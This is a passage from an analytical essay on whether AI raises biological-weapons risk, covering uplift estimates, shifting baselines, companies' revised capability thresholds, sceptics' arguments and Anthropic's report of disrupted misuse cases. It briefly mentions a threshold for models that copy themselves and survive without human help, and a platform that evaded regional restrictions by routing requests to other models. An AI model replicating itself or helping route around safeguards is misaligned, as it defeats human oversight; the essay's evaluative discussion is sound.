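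The claim that experts benefit first is less secure, because it confuses ability with uplift. An expert with AI will probably reach a dangerous level of ability before a novice with AI does. But uplift is the change that AI makes, and an expert who can already do most of the work may gain very little. OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger gain for experts than for students, but the experts used a less restricted model than the students did. No published wet-lab trial appears to have measured uplift for experts.

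The main objection to the reply is that there are far more novices than experts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how many people could make a virus in a laboratory if a future AI system could coach them through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. His estimates, shown in the first four columns below, can be used to compare the two concerns. The other columns are derived from them.

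| Group | People | Able without AI | Able with AI | Ratio | Difference in points | Additional people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 million |

The PhDs have the largest uplift if we measure it as a difference, but the smallest if we measure it as a ratio or count the additional people. So "experts gain more" and "novices gain more" can both describe the same numbers.

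Righetti also assumes that a capable PhD has about a 0.3 in a million chance of trying to make a virus each year, compared with 0.03 in a million for capable graduates and 0.01 in a million for other capable people. He assumes that AI would double the last two rates. Multiplying each rate by the number of people able to make a virus in that group gives the expected number of capable people who try. Without AI, about 53% of them are PhDs. With AI, about 9% are, and the other two groups account for about 95% of the increase in the number who try. These shares leave out the chance that the police or other defences stop an attacker, which also differs between the groups.

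On these numbers, experts account for much of the existing danger, but novices and ordinary graduates account for nearly all of the danger such an AI system would add. The numbers are rough. Righetti estimates that this system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, but his range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Still, they make novice uplift hard to dismiss. A more reasonable view is that trials with experts could provide an earlier signal, while trials with novices measure a danger that could become much larger.

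The concern about experts predates the laboratory result, so it isn't an ad hoc reply to it. OpenAI had recruited 50 PhDs two years before that result appeared, and Righetti had given separate numbers for experts and novices in 2025. But the warnings and forecasts that Active Site tested were about novices. A concern about experts can be a good second warning, but it doesn't make a failed forecast about novices correct.

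Some people reply that novices were the wrong people to test. If they would have cited a large effect in the trial as proof of danger, they can't call novices irrelevant only because the trial didn't find one. They should also give little weight to a later positive result with novices, unless they can explain why it would be informative when a negative one wasn't.

Researchers could fairly test the concern about experts. Because experts vary a great deal, each one would do two similar, harmless laboratory tasks, one with AI and one without, and the researchers would compare that person's two results. Half of the experts would use AI first. Those who expect experts to gain first should say how large a gain they predict, and whether they mean more successes or only faster work.

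### Measuring only what the newest model adds

People can also make uplift look small forever by changing the baseline. They can compare a new model with the models already available, instead of comparing a person using the new model with a person using the internet. The difference in risk from a chosen baseline is called marginal risk.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to compare it with what is already available. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model that merely copies abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk, so holding it back would achieve little. But this comparison can't show how much risk AI has added in total.

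Suppose 5% of people can complete a task with only the internet, and each new generation of models makes success 1.2 times as likely as the previous generation did.

| Generation | Success rate with this model | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 12.4% | 2.1 points | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 31.0% | 5.2 points | 26.0 points |

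For the first generation, the previous tool is the internet. A trial with 77 people in each group would usually fail to detect each of these steps, so developers could report "no significant marginal uplift" for most or all of the ten generations. But a trial of the same size comparing the tenth generation with the internet alone would almost certainly detect the combined effect.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers already use different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect in which total risk rises undetected. The small trial in the Beam report compared a new model with Kimi K3. If a comparison like this finds no difference, that result alone can't show whether both models are harmless or both are dangerous.

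Open-weight models make the problem worse because developers can't take them back. Each open release permanently raises the baseline, so the next release looks less risky by comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this "a slippery slope". People can also fine-tune an open model after its release, so even an accurate comparison on release day may understate the uplift the model later provides.

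Competition can have a similar effect before a model exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to do the same. Every company could then claim that its own model changes little, even though their combined effect would be large.

One solution is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without any language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. This prevents each release from resetting the comparison, but a world without AI is becoming harder to recreate in a trial. Zhang and colleagues had to keep Google's AI summaries from the internet-only group. In January 2024, about half of the students in OpenAI's study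 already used language models every day. Researchers can take a chatbot away from participants during a trial, but not whatever they have already learned from it.

Developers should therefore report both comparisons where they can. Comparing a new model with existing ones helps them decide whether holding it back would prevent anything, but only the comparison with no AI can test the original warnings. Amodei's 2023 testimony was about steps that people couldn't learn from Google or textbooks, so anyone judging it has to use the no-AI baseline, however good competing models have become since.

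## Moving the capability threshold

Developers can avoid many disputes about uplift by setting a capability threshold, which defines in advance what would count as dangerous. If a developer states the threshold and tests each new model against it, anyone can later ask whether a model reached it and whether the developer acted as promised.

The method fails if the developer moves the threshold whenever a model gets near it. "Not yet dangerous" would then be true of every model, however capable. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, because crossing a threshold brings costs and delays. "Not yet" can therefore be a company's way to reassure people about its products as well as a way to defend an old warning.

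### How the first thresholds worked

Anthropic (2023) was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). ASL-3 applied to models that would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It expected its ASL-3 commitments to become relevant "in the next year or two".

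Anthropic wanted its tests to give early warning. It planned to repeat them whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It also aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to detect a model with a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. If a model fell just below that point, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

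If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It also decided beforehand that if the test proved too cautious, it would continue training only after confirming that the model was not close to the dangerous level, building new tests, and updating the policy.

This came close to Popper's demand that people agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, but the measurement was weak. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It replaced the number with a requirement to estimate informally what further improvements would add.

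### How the wording changed

The table below lists the main changes since then to the biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and its successors, and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which first appeared in December 2023. A clarification states the same threshold more precisely. A higher bar means a model must be more dangerous to meet the threshold, and a lower bar means it can be less dangerous.

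| Company and date | What changed | Kind of change | How close models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | ASL-3 now requires help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Clarification for novices, higher bar for experts | Seven months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A new upper level covers help for "moderately resourced state programs" | Addition, which covers some experts again | Two months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 |
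| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helping an expert develop a new kind of threat no longer counts as High | Higher bar for experts | Two months after OpenAI called its models "on the cusp" for novices |
| Anthropic, February 2026, lower level | The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and nuclear and radiological weapons no longer count | Higher bar | Nine months after Anthropic began treating models as past this level |
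| Anthropic, February 2026, upper level | "State programs" became "threat actors", and the harm must be "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Lower bar for who receives help, higher bar for harm | In the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it placed below this level |
| Anthropic, May 2026, upper level | "Far beyond" became "comparable to or worse than", and "significantly help" became "functionally substitute for" scarce experts | Lower bar for harm, higher bar for help | Two days before Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 |

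Five of the six changes raised the capability threshold in some respect, and two of those five also lowered it in another, so the companies did not simply raise it each time. But most of the changes came when models were already near or past a threshold, which is when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious.

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped counting help for experts towards the lower level. Anthropic's 2023 wording had covered any large increase in risk, whoever received the help. OpenAI's original High level had included helping experts develop new threats, as well as helping people with basic training. OpenAI still counted help for experts in its top level, Critical, but only for highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". For anyone who thinks experts will benefit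 from AI first, these changes are a serious loss, because a model could now help a trained biologist a great deal before it reached any threshold.

The companies also improved their thresholds by adding details that make them much easier to test. OpenAI fixed its baseline at the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses the online resources of 2023 as its baseline and describes hypothetical attackers who have funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge.

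In the main table of the same document, Anthropic counted help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but in the appendix it counted help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helps with only one part of the process would meet the second definition but not the first, so this ambiguity could decide a close case. Anthropic also wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it kept a confidential list of the abilities that would lead it to act. Anthropic has good security reasons to keep such a list secret, but outsiders can't tell if the list changes.

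The revision of May 2026 is the hardest to judge. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that followed in July, a model reaches the upper level if it can replace expertise that perhaps only a few hundred specialists have. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could then do without such a specialist. Soon after the May revision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below this level, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

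That is close to the help described in the February wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which required a model to "significantly help" such people. That help alone would not have met the threshold, because the February wording also required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic said it revised the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". This is plausible, since the new threshold is more concrete and covers less extreme weapons, and the timing doesn't prove a bad motive. But without a verdict under both wordings, readers can't tell whether Mythos 5 fell short of a better threshold or merely a higher one.

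Developers can also remove a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the old Critical level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

### The level that Anthropic never defined

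In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It didn't want to guess about distant systems, but it wanted the next level ready when a model approached it. On 31 March 2025 it withdrew the promise, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The definition was probably already due when Anthropic withdrew the promise, since it must have started training Claude Opus 4 by then.

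Anthropic kept part of its promise. In the same March update, it named a higher capability level, which concerns state programmes, but left the matching safeguards to "a future update". In February 2026, Transformer noted that Anthropic had still not officially defined them.

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the plan. It now uses the AI Safety Levels only for safeguards that already exist, because it considers a list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make. The July version was still current in November 2026, so Anthropic has never defined ASL-4 and no longer plans to.

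The rewrite also changed what Anthropic will do if a model reaches the upper level. In 2025, the company expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards. It now plans protections "at least as strong as" those of ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry but will not commit to meeting it alone.

Anthropic (2026) was open about the reasons. Some of the safeguards it had in mind might be impossible for one company to provide, and the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep.

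This is a good defence of the rewrite, but it also exposes a weakness in the original idea, because a promise to act at a future capability level is worth little if the company can withdraw it as that level approaches. During these years, Anthropic kept warning about biological weapons and strengthened its safeguards, but it repeatedly put off deciding how to respond to the next level of danger.

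### From "it can" to "we cannot rule it out"

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would act when a model triggered a test. In October 2024 it reversed the burden of proof by requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. By 2025 Anthropic had committed in writing to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold if it could not make that case.

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It described this as a precaution, because the model's results had improved so much that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later, when it classified ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Anthropic was applying a rule it had already written, rather than devising an ad hoc response to the test results.

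This kind of reasoning lowers the bar for acting, and the main argument for it is that proof may come too late. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. By the earlier rule for precautions, the safeguard is worth paying for once the chance of that disaster is above 0.02%. A developer that waited for definitive evidence would not act until the chance was close to 100%. The developer can also relax a safeguard if it proves unnecessary, but can't undo an attack.

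The counterargument is that hardly any test can rule out a danger. If 77 novices attempted a task with AI and none succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 3.8%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, researchers would need to test about 3,000 people and see no successes. Even that rate could matter, because in a population of 200 million, the size of Righetti's largest group, 200,000 people would be able to do the task.

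"We cannot rule it out" may therefore be true of almost any strong model, dangerous or not, in which case it isn't evidence either way. Anthropic's statement was somewhat informative in May 2025 because the company had been able to make a case for the safety of its earlier models. The statement is much less informative when a company repeats it for every later model.

By February 2026 Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened its case. People who believe the warning therefore have as much reason as sceptics to want a clearer answer.

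The language can also become more confident even when the answer is no clearer. In the same month, according to Transformer, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". This wording is consistent with the zone of ambiguity if "demonstrated" refers to test scores and the ambiguity is about real attacks. But many readers will probably think the model has demonstrated the dangerous ability itself.

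A precautionary classification can be temporary. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity and slowed the release of Astra. By September it had settled the question. In biology, where it can't test as directly, OpenAI could still set a date for reviewing the classification.

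Outsiders also need to know whether the promised safeguards are in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argued that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters for biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this the most serious finding in the company's risk report. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but the gap began the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, and the public learned of it 15 months later.

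### The argument for harder tests

A 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains how developers can keep testing models without ever reaching a conclusion. AI systems had scored in the top 1% of entrants in a biology olympiad, but critics objected that the questions tested facts anyone could look up. The UK AI Safety Institute then used questions that people could not easily answer with a search engine, and the best models did about as well as PhD students, but this was still a test of knowledge. Models did much worse than PhD researchers on a further test, which involved correcting faulty laboratory methods, although only the researchers could use tools.

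The post then describes a hypothetical case in which a later model passes this test too, and a laboratory trial finds that AI helps novices. Critics could still reply that the task was too easy, that terrorists don't have professional laboratories, or that making a weapon is only one part of an attack. Each objection is reasonable, but together they mean that people are reassured when a model fails a test and only ask for a harder test when it passes.

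The post warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. Anthropic's zone of ambiguity is close to what the post described. The prediction could have failed, for example if models had stopped improving on the tests or the tests had settled the question.

The proposed remedy is to start with the most convincing test and work backwards. In the post's example, people without expertise would have three months, $50,000 and a basic laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI and half only the internet. The Active Site trial went only part of the way towards this. According to the post, even the ideal trial would leave room for disagreement about the result, since some people might find a 5% success rate alarming and others only 50%. The post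 therefore recommends that experts and decision-makers agree on the test beforehand.

The post's argument is not a reason to ignore the easier tests. If a dangerous model would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time, someone who starts out 10% confident that the model is dangerous should be only 15% confident after one pass, but just over 50% confident after passes on five independent tests like it. Real tests overlap a great deal, so their combined effect would be smaller. Even so, a developer that dismisses each pass as inconclusive and returns to 10% makes the same error as someone who restarts the waiting period after every quiet year, but underestimates the danger instead of overestimating it.

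### When a new test becomes a delay

Replacing a test that models have passed is often right. If every new model scores near the top, the test can no longer show which is more capable. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for testing in stages, with harder tests only for models that did well on easier ones. Doctors do the same when they follow up a positive result on a cheap screening test with a more accurate test. But they keep the first result in the patient's file and know which result on the second test would lead to treatment.

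Whether a developer is justified in adopting a harder test after a model passes the old one depends largely on what it said about the old test beforehand. If it called the old test an early warning, following it with a harder one improves measurement. If it presented the test as a measure of danger and found fault with it only after a model passed, it is probably deferring the decision. The developer should also be able to name what the old test missed, so that researchers know what to measure next. They can respond to "written questions don't measure practical skill" by running a laboratory trial, but they can't work out from "the evidence isn't conclusive" what to test.

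Anthropic once raised a capability threshold openly, though for a different danger. Its 2023 policy required ASL-3 for models that showed early signs that they could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, it decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not require ASL-3 and should prompt further testing instead. People may disagree with the decision, but the old threshold, the new rule and the reason for the change are all public.

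In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The trade-off is real, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) describes a similar one in biosecurity, where lists of regulated pathogens create clear rules but can't keep up with new technology. By February 2026 Anthropic was writing that it could not give detailed advance notice of which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. This makes deferral much harder to detect, because outsiders have no earlier commitment to a test against which to check the developer's later decisions.

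Once every model passes a written test, assessments have to rely more on expert judgement. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was below the upper biological level, and noted that the conclusion depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for that level that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Experts may well give a better answer than a test that every model passes. But outsiders can't easily check whether a panel of experts has become harder to alarm, whereas they can rerun an automated test on the next model and compare the scores.

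A developer can reduce this problem by running both the old and new tests on at least one model. Before using the new test, it should publish the pass mark and what it will do if the model passes. OpenAI, which is considering retiring two of its four written biology tests, could do this with their replacements.

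## When sceptics make the same moves

Like developers, sceptics who doubt that AI adds much to the danger of biological attacks ask for harder tests once a model has passed the old ones. They can always say that the real evidence will begin with the next test, just as people who warn about misuse can always say that the danger will begin with the next model. If only an attack would change the sceptics' minds, their reassurance is as hard to test as the warning.

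### From textbook questions to the laboratory

The early tests mostly covered textbook knowledge. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' evaluations for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and found that by June 2025 models had close to perfect scores on most of these benchmarks. Sceptics could fairly object that answering quiz questions is not laboratory work.

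SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, to measure something closer to that work. Many of its troubleshooting questions depend on tacit knowledge, and SecureBio tried to choose ones that people couldn't answer by searching the internet. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*.

The virologists themselves averaged about 22%, which shows that the test was hard. But sceptics can also argue that because people who get nearly four in five of these questions wrong still run successful experiments, a high score can't be necessary for laboratory work and may not be enough either.

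Ho and Berg considered this test much more informative than the other common benchmarks, but concluded that developers' evaluations did not fully address the most sceptical positions. Some sceptics say the main obstacle is physical skill, which a written test can't measure. Others say it is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought that the first group probably exaggerated, but that answering them would require wet-lab trials.

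They also doubted that wet-lab trials would settle the matter, because of limits such as a ready-made laboratory and a short duration, which Active Site later acknowledged in its own trial. Every ethical trial will differ from a real plot in some way like this, so anyone who dislikes the result will have a reason to discount it.

So it matters which evidence sceptics asked for before they knew the results. In December 2024, months before o3 took the virology test, Peppin and colleagues argued that the science didn't support the popular fears about AI and biology. They asked for controlled experiments under realistic conditions, and for analysis of the whole chain from a malicious idea to the release of a pathogen.

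| Evidence | Result by December 2026 | Had sceptics asked for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook questions | Models score near the top | Apparently not as something that would persuade them |
| Written troubleshooting | o3 outscored 94% of virologists | Apparently not as something that would persuade them |
| Controlled wet-lab trial | No significant uplift from mid-2025 models | Yes, by December 2024 |
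| Harmless stand-in for the whole process | No published trial | Partly, since they wanted analysis of the whole chain |
| A real attack | None publicly known | Nobody proposes this, but it is all that remains if every trial is too artificial |

It is therefore unfair to accuse sceptics, or at least Peppin and colleagues, of inventing the demand for laboratory evidence after models passed the written tests. But they specified only the kind of experiment they wanted, not how much uplift it would have to find. The Active Site trial then came out in the sceptics' favour, so they haven't yet had to show whether they would accept an alarming result from the same kind of trial.

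### Tests that can only reassure

Ho and Berg wrote that a poor score on the public benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas a good score is "highly ambiguous". This is a sensible description of how informative the two results are. But some sceptics go further and treat a good score as no evidence at all, which is inconsistent if a poor score would have reassured them. Probability theory requires that

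P(dangerous) = P(fail) × P(dangerous if it fails) + P(pass) × P(dangerous if it passes)

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance a model is dangerous and is 90% sure it will fail a certain test. If a failure would lower that estimate of danger to 8%, a pass has to raise it to 28%. The more confidently someone expected the model to fail, the more a pass should worry them.

Most experts did expect models to fail the virology test for years. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 could already do so in April 2025. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than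 100,000 deaths in 2028, and raised this to 1.5% if AI could match the best team.

The institute later surveyed another 77 people for a study of the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. This is what we would see if experts took a test less seriously once a model had passed it, but it doesn't prove that they did. The respondents were different, the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, and estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. Developers had also added safeguards, which the experts in the earlier survey thought could remove much of the extra risk.

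The later survey did more to prevent this, because it asked people what they would conclude from various laboratory results. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. Of the 65 participants who answered again after learning the actual result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models. If the figure turns out to be 25%, Parry and colleagues will have a record of how much these people said such a result should raise their estimates.

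### Whether tacit knowledge will keep novices out

The most developed sceptical argument comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes how one Soviet facility sent another the plans for an anthrax weapon. The second facility had 400 pages of documents and a sample, but failed for two years to make the weapon. Even after the weapon's designers came to help in person, the work took three more years and produced a different weapon from the one in the documents.

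Experts may not realise how much they know. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make such a weapon, they first said it would be easy, but they changed their minds when she asked them to go through the stages one by one. Forecasts for the Active Site trial fit this pattern. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. There were only 17 virologists, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone can be very good at laboratory work and bad at judging how hard it is for others.

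Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies the argument to AI. She says novices can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports this claim for mid-2025 models, which gave some novices bad advice, but it found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes. This part of her case gets weaker as models improve. She also argues that even perfect instructions wouldn't give a novice practical skill or the ability to adapt to a new laboratory, an objection that applies to any model that only gives advice, however good.

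Much of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who reduce it to tips that someone could write down. In her view, some of it is personal and even unconscious, some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some is part of how an organisation works. A written test can therefore measure only a small part of it. She held this view long before chatbots existed, so she didn't invent it to explain away their test scores. But if a model passes a test of one kind of tacit knowledge, a sceptic can always say that another kind is the one that matters. We can still test the prediction that follows from her view, that people relying on AI will keep failing at the physical work even as the models improve.

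Like Amodei's, her position has become stronger in the retelling. George Mason University (2024) wrote in its summary of the interview that even AI "does not overcome this barrier". In the interview itself, she said she couldn't rule out someone using AI to make a biological weapon. She wanted to know whether a new technology would help not at all, by half a percent or by 10%, and agreed that 10% would be a lot. She also said she would worry about a technology that made biological agents behave more predictably outside the laboratory. She deserves credit for naming this in advance, but it doesn't tell us what a chatbot would have to do to change her mind.

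SecureBio replied to this kind of argument in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use the term for everything from handling basic equipment to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They separate the skills by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
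| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new kinds of failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues concede that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. But they say the simplest kind of misuse doesn't need such judgement, and that basic skills are within reach of many people. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems.

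Those numbers show that people can learn when they have teachers, equipment and no need for secrecy, but they are much weaker evidence about someone working alone and in hiding. The claim that misuse needs only basic skills matters more, because if it is true, most of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes would be a barrier to a state weapons programme but not to a simpler attack. Detailed evidence for that claim could help an attacker, so SecureBio has a good reason not to publish it, but outsiders then cannot check the premise on which the reply depends.

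Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which fits SecureBio's view that single skills are learnable. Fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks, which fits the view that combining skills is much harder. Hong and colleagues found that, among the 128 people who stayed for the full study, about 80% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the analysis leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is less reliable than the comparison of the full groups.

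Better experiments could separate the two views without anyone attempting anything dangerous.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Advice from AI can't replace working beside an experienced person | Teams with AI reproduce a difficult but harmless experiment as often as teams that its designers visit and train |
| Novices will keep failing however good the models are | A large wet-lab trial finds that newer models multiply the success rate |
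| Novices can learn the basic skills within months | Most still fail at harmless versions of the basic tasks after several months of practice |
| Newer models will give novices much more practical help | Several large trials find no rise in success while written scores keep going up |

The experiment in the first row would be especially useful because it is a peaceful version of what happened with the Soviet anthrax weapon, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory makes a clear prediction about it.

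### The record of biological misuse

As of December 2026, there is no public record of AI making a biological mass-casualty attack possible. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in detail the five cases that the company disrupted. Anthropic believes that no company had published such evidence before. We can therefore infer little from the lack of earlier cases, because companies had not been reporting what they saw.

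All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one, a platform serving dozens of researchers had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. Claude's safeguards blocked a grant application for military institute research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform's developer later arranged for sensitive requests to go to other companies' models. In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

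Claude gave more substantial help in a third case, where Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The safeguards allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, though one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The safeguards barely intervened in these two cases because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new molecules.

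People who read the same report came to different conclusions. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. He said the secrecy might be a sign of such a programme, or the scientists might simply have wanted the best tools for their careers.

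The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina draws both conclusions. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), she cites the cases as proof that people are already trying to use AI to do harm, which goes further than Anthropic did. She then says that the AI only sped up knowledge and that the physical work remains. That is true, but it isn't very reassuring about these people. They are professional scientists who already have tacit knowledge, so it can't be a barrier to them, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

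Both sides can cite the five cases as support because both would have expected something like them. State-linked scientists will use AI for worrying research if it is making biological weapons easier to develop, but even if it isn't, scientists will use it for ordinary work, some of which will look worrying. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The published cases are the most notable ones, not a typical sample.

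A case would favour one side only if it showed that the researcher intended harm, or that AI got them past a step they couldn't have managed without it. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude but usually not what they do in the laboratory, so it can rarely show either. We also learn almost nothing from the cases about novices, the subject of the best-known warnings. The cases do count against a sceptic who thought that nobody with access to dangerous pathogens would bother to use a chatbot.

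### One attack and many quiet years

A single attack would refute a sceptic's claim that AI will never enable a mass-casualty attack. If someone instead claims that AI will eventually enable one, without giving a date, an attack would confirm the claim, but no number of years without one could refute it. The sceptic's claim is therefore more scientific in Popper's sense. That doesn't make it more likely to be true, and waiting for it to be refuted would mean waiting for an attack that kills many people.

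Even after an attack, a sceptic could argue that the attackers would have managed with the internet alone. To test that, investigators would need to recover the attackers' conversations with the AI and establish what they could have done without it. But if the evidence showed that the attackers had depended on AI, the sceptic would be proved wrong, whereas people who had warned of such an attack for 20 years without giving a date would never have been.

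Most people on both sides deal in probabilities, and for them the difference is one of degree. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% and another at 0.3%, both figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. An epidemic next year would be five times as likely on the higher figure as on the lower, while a year without one would be only about 1% less likely. It would therefore take about 133 years without an epidemic to offset the evidence from one epidemic.

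## Deferral after failed doomsday prophecies

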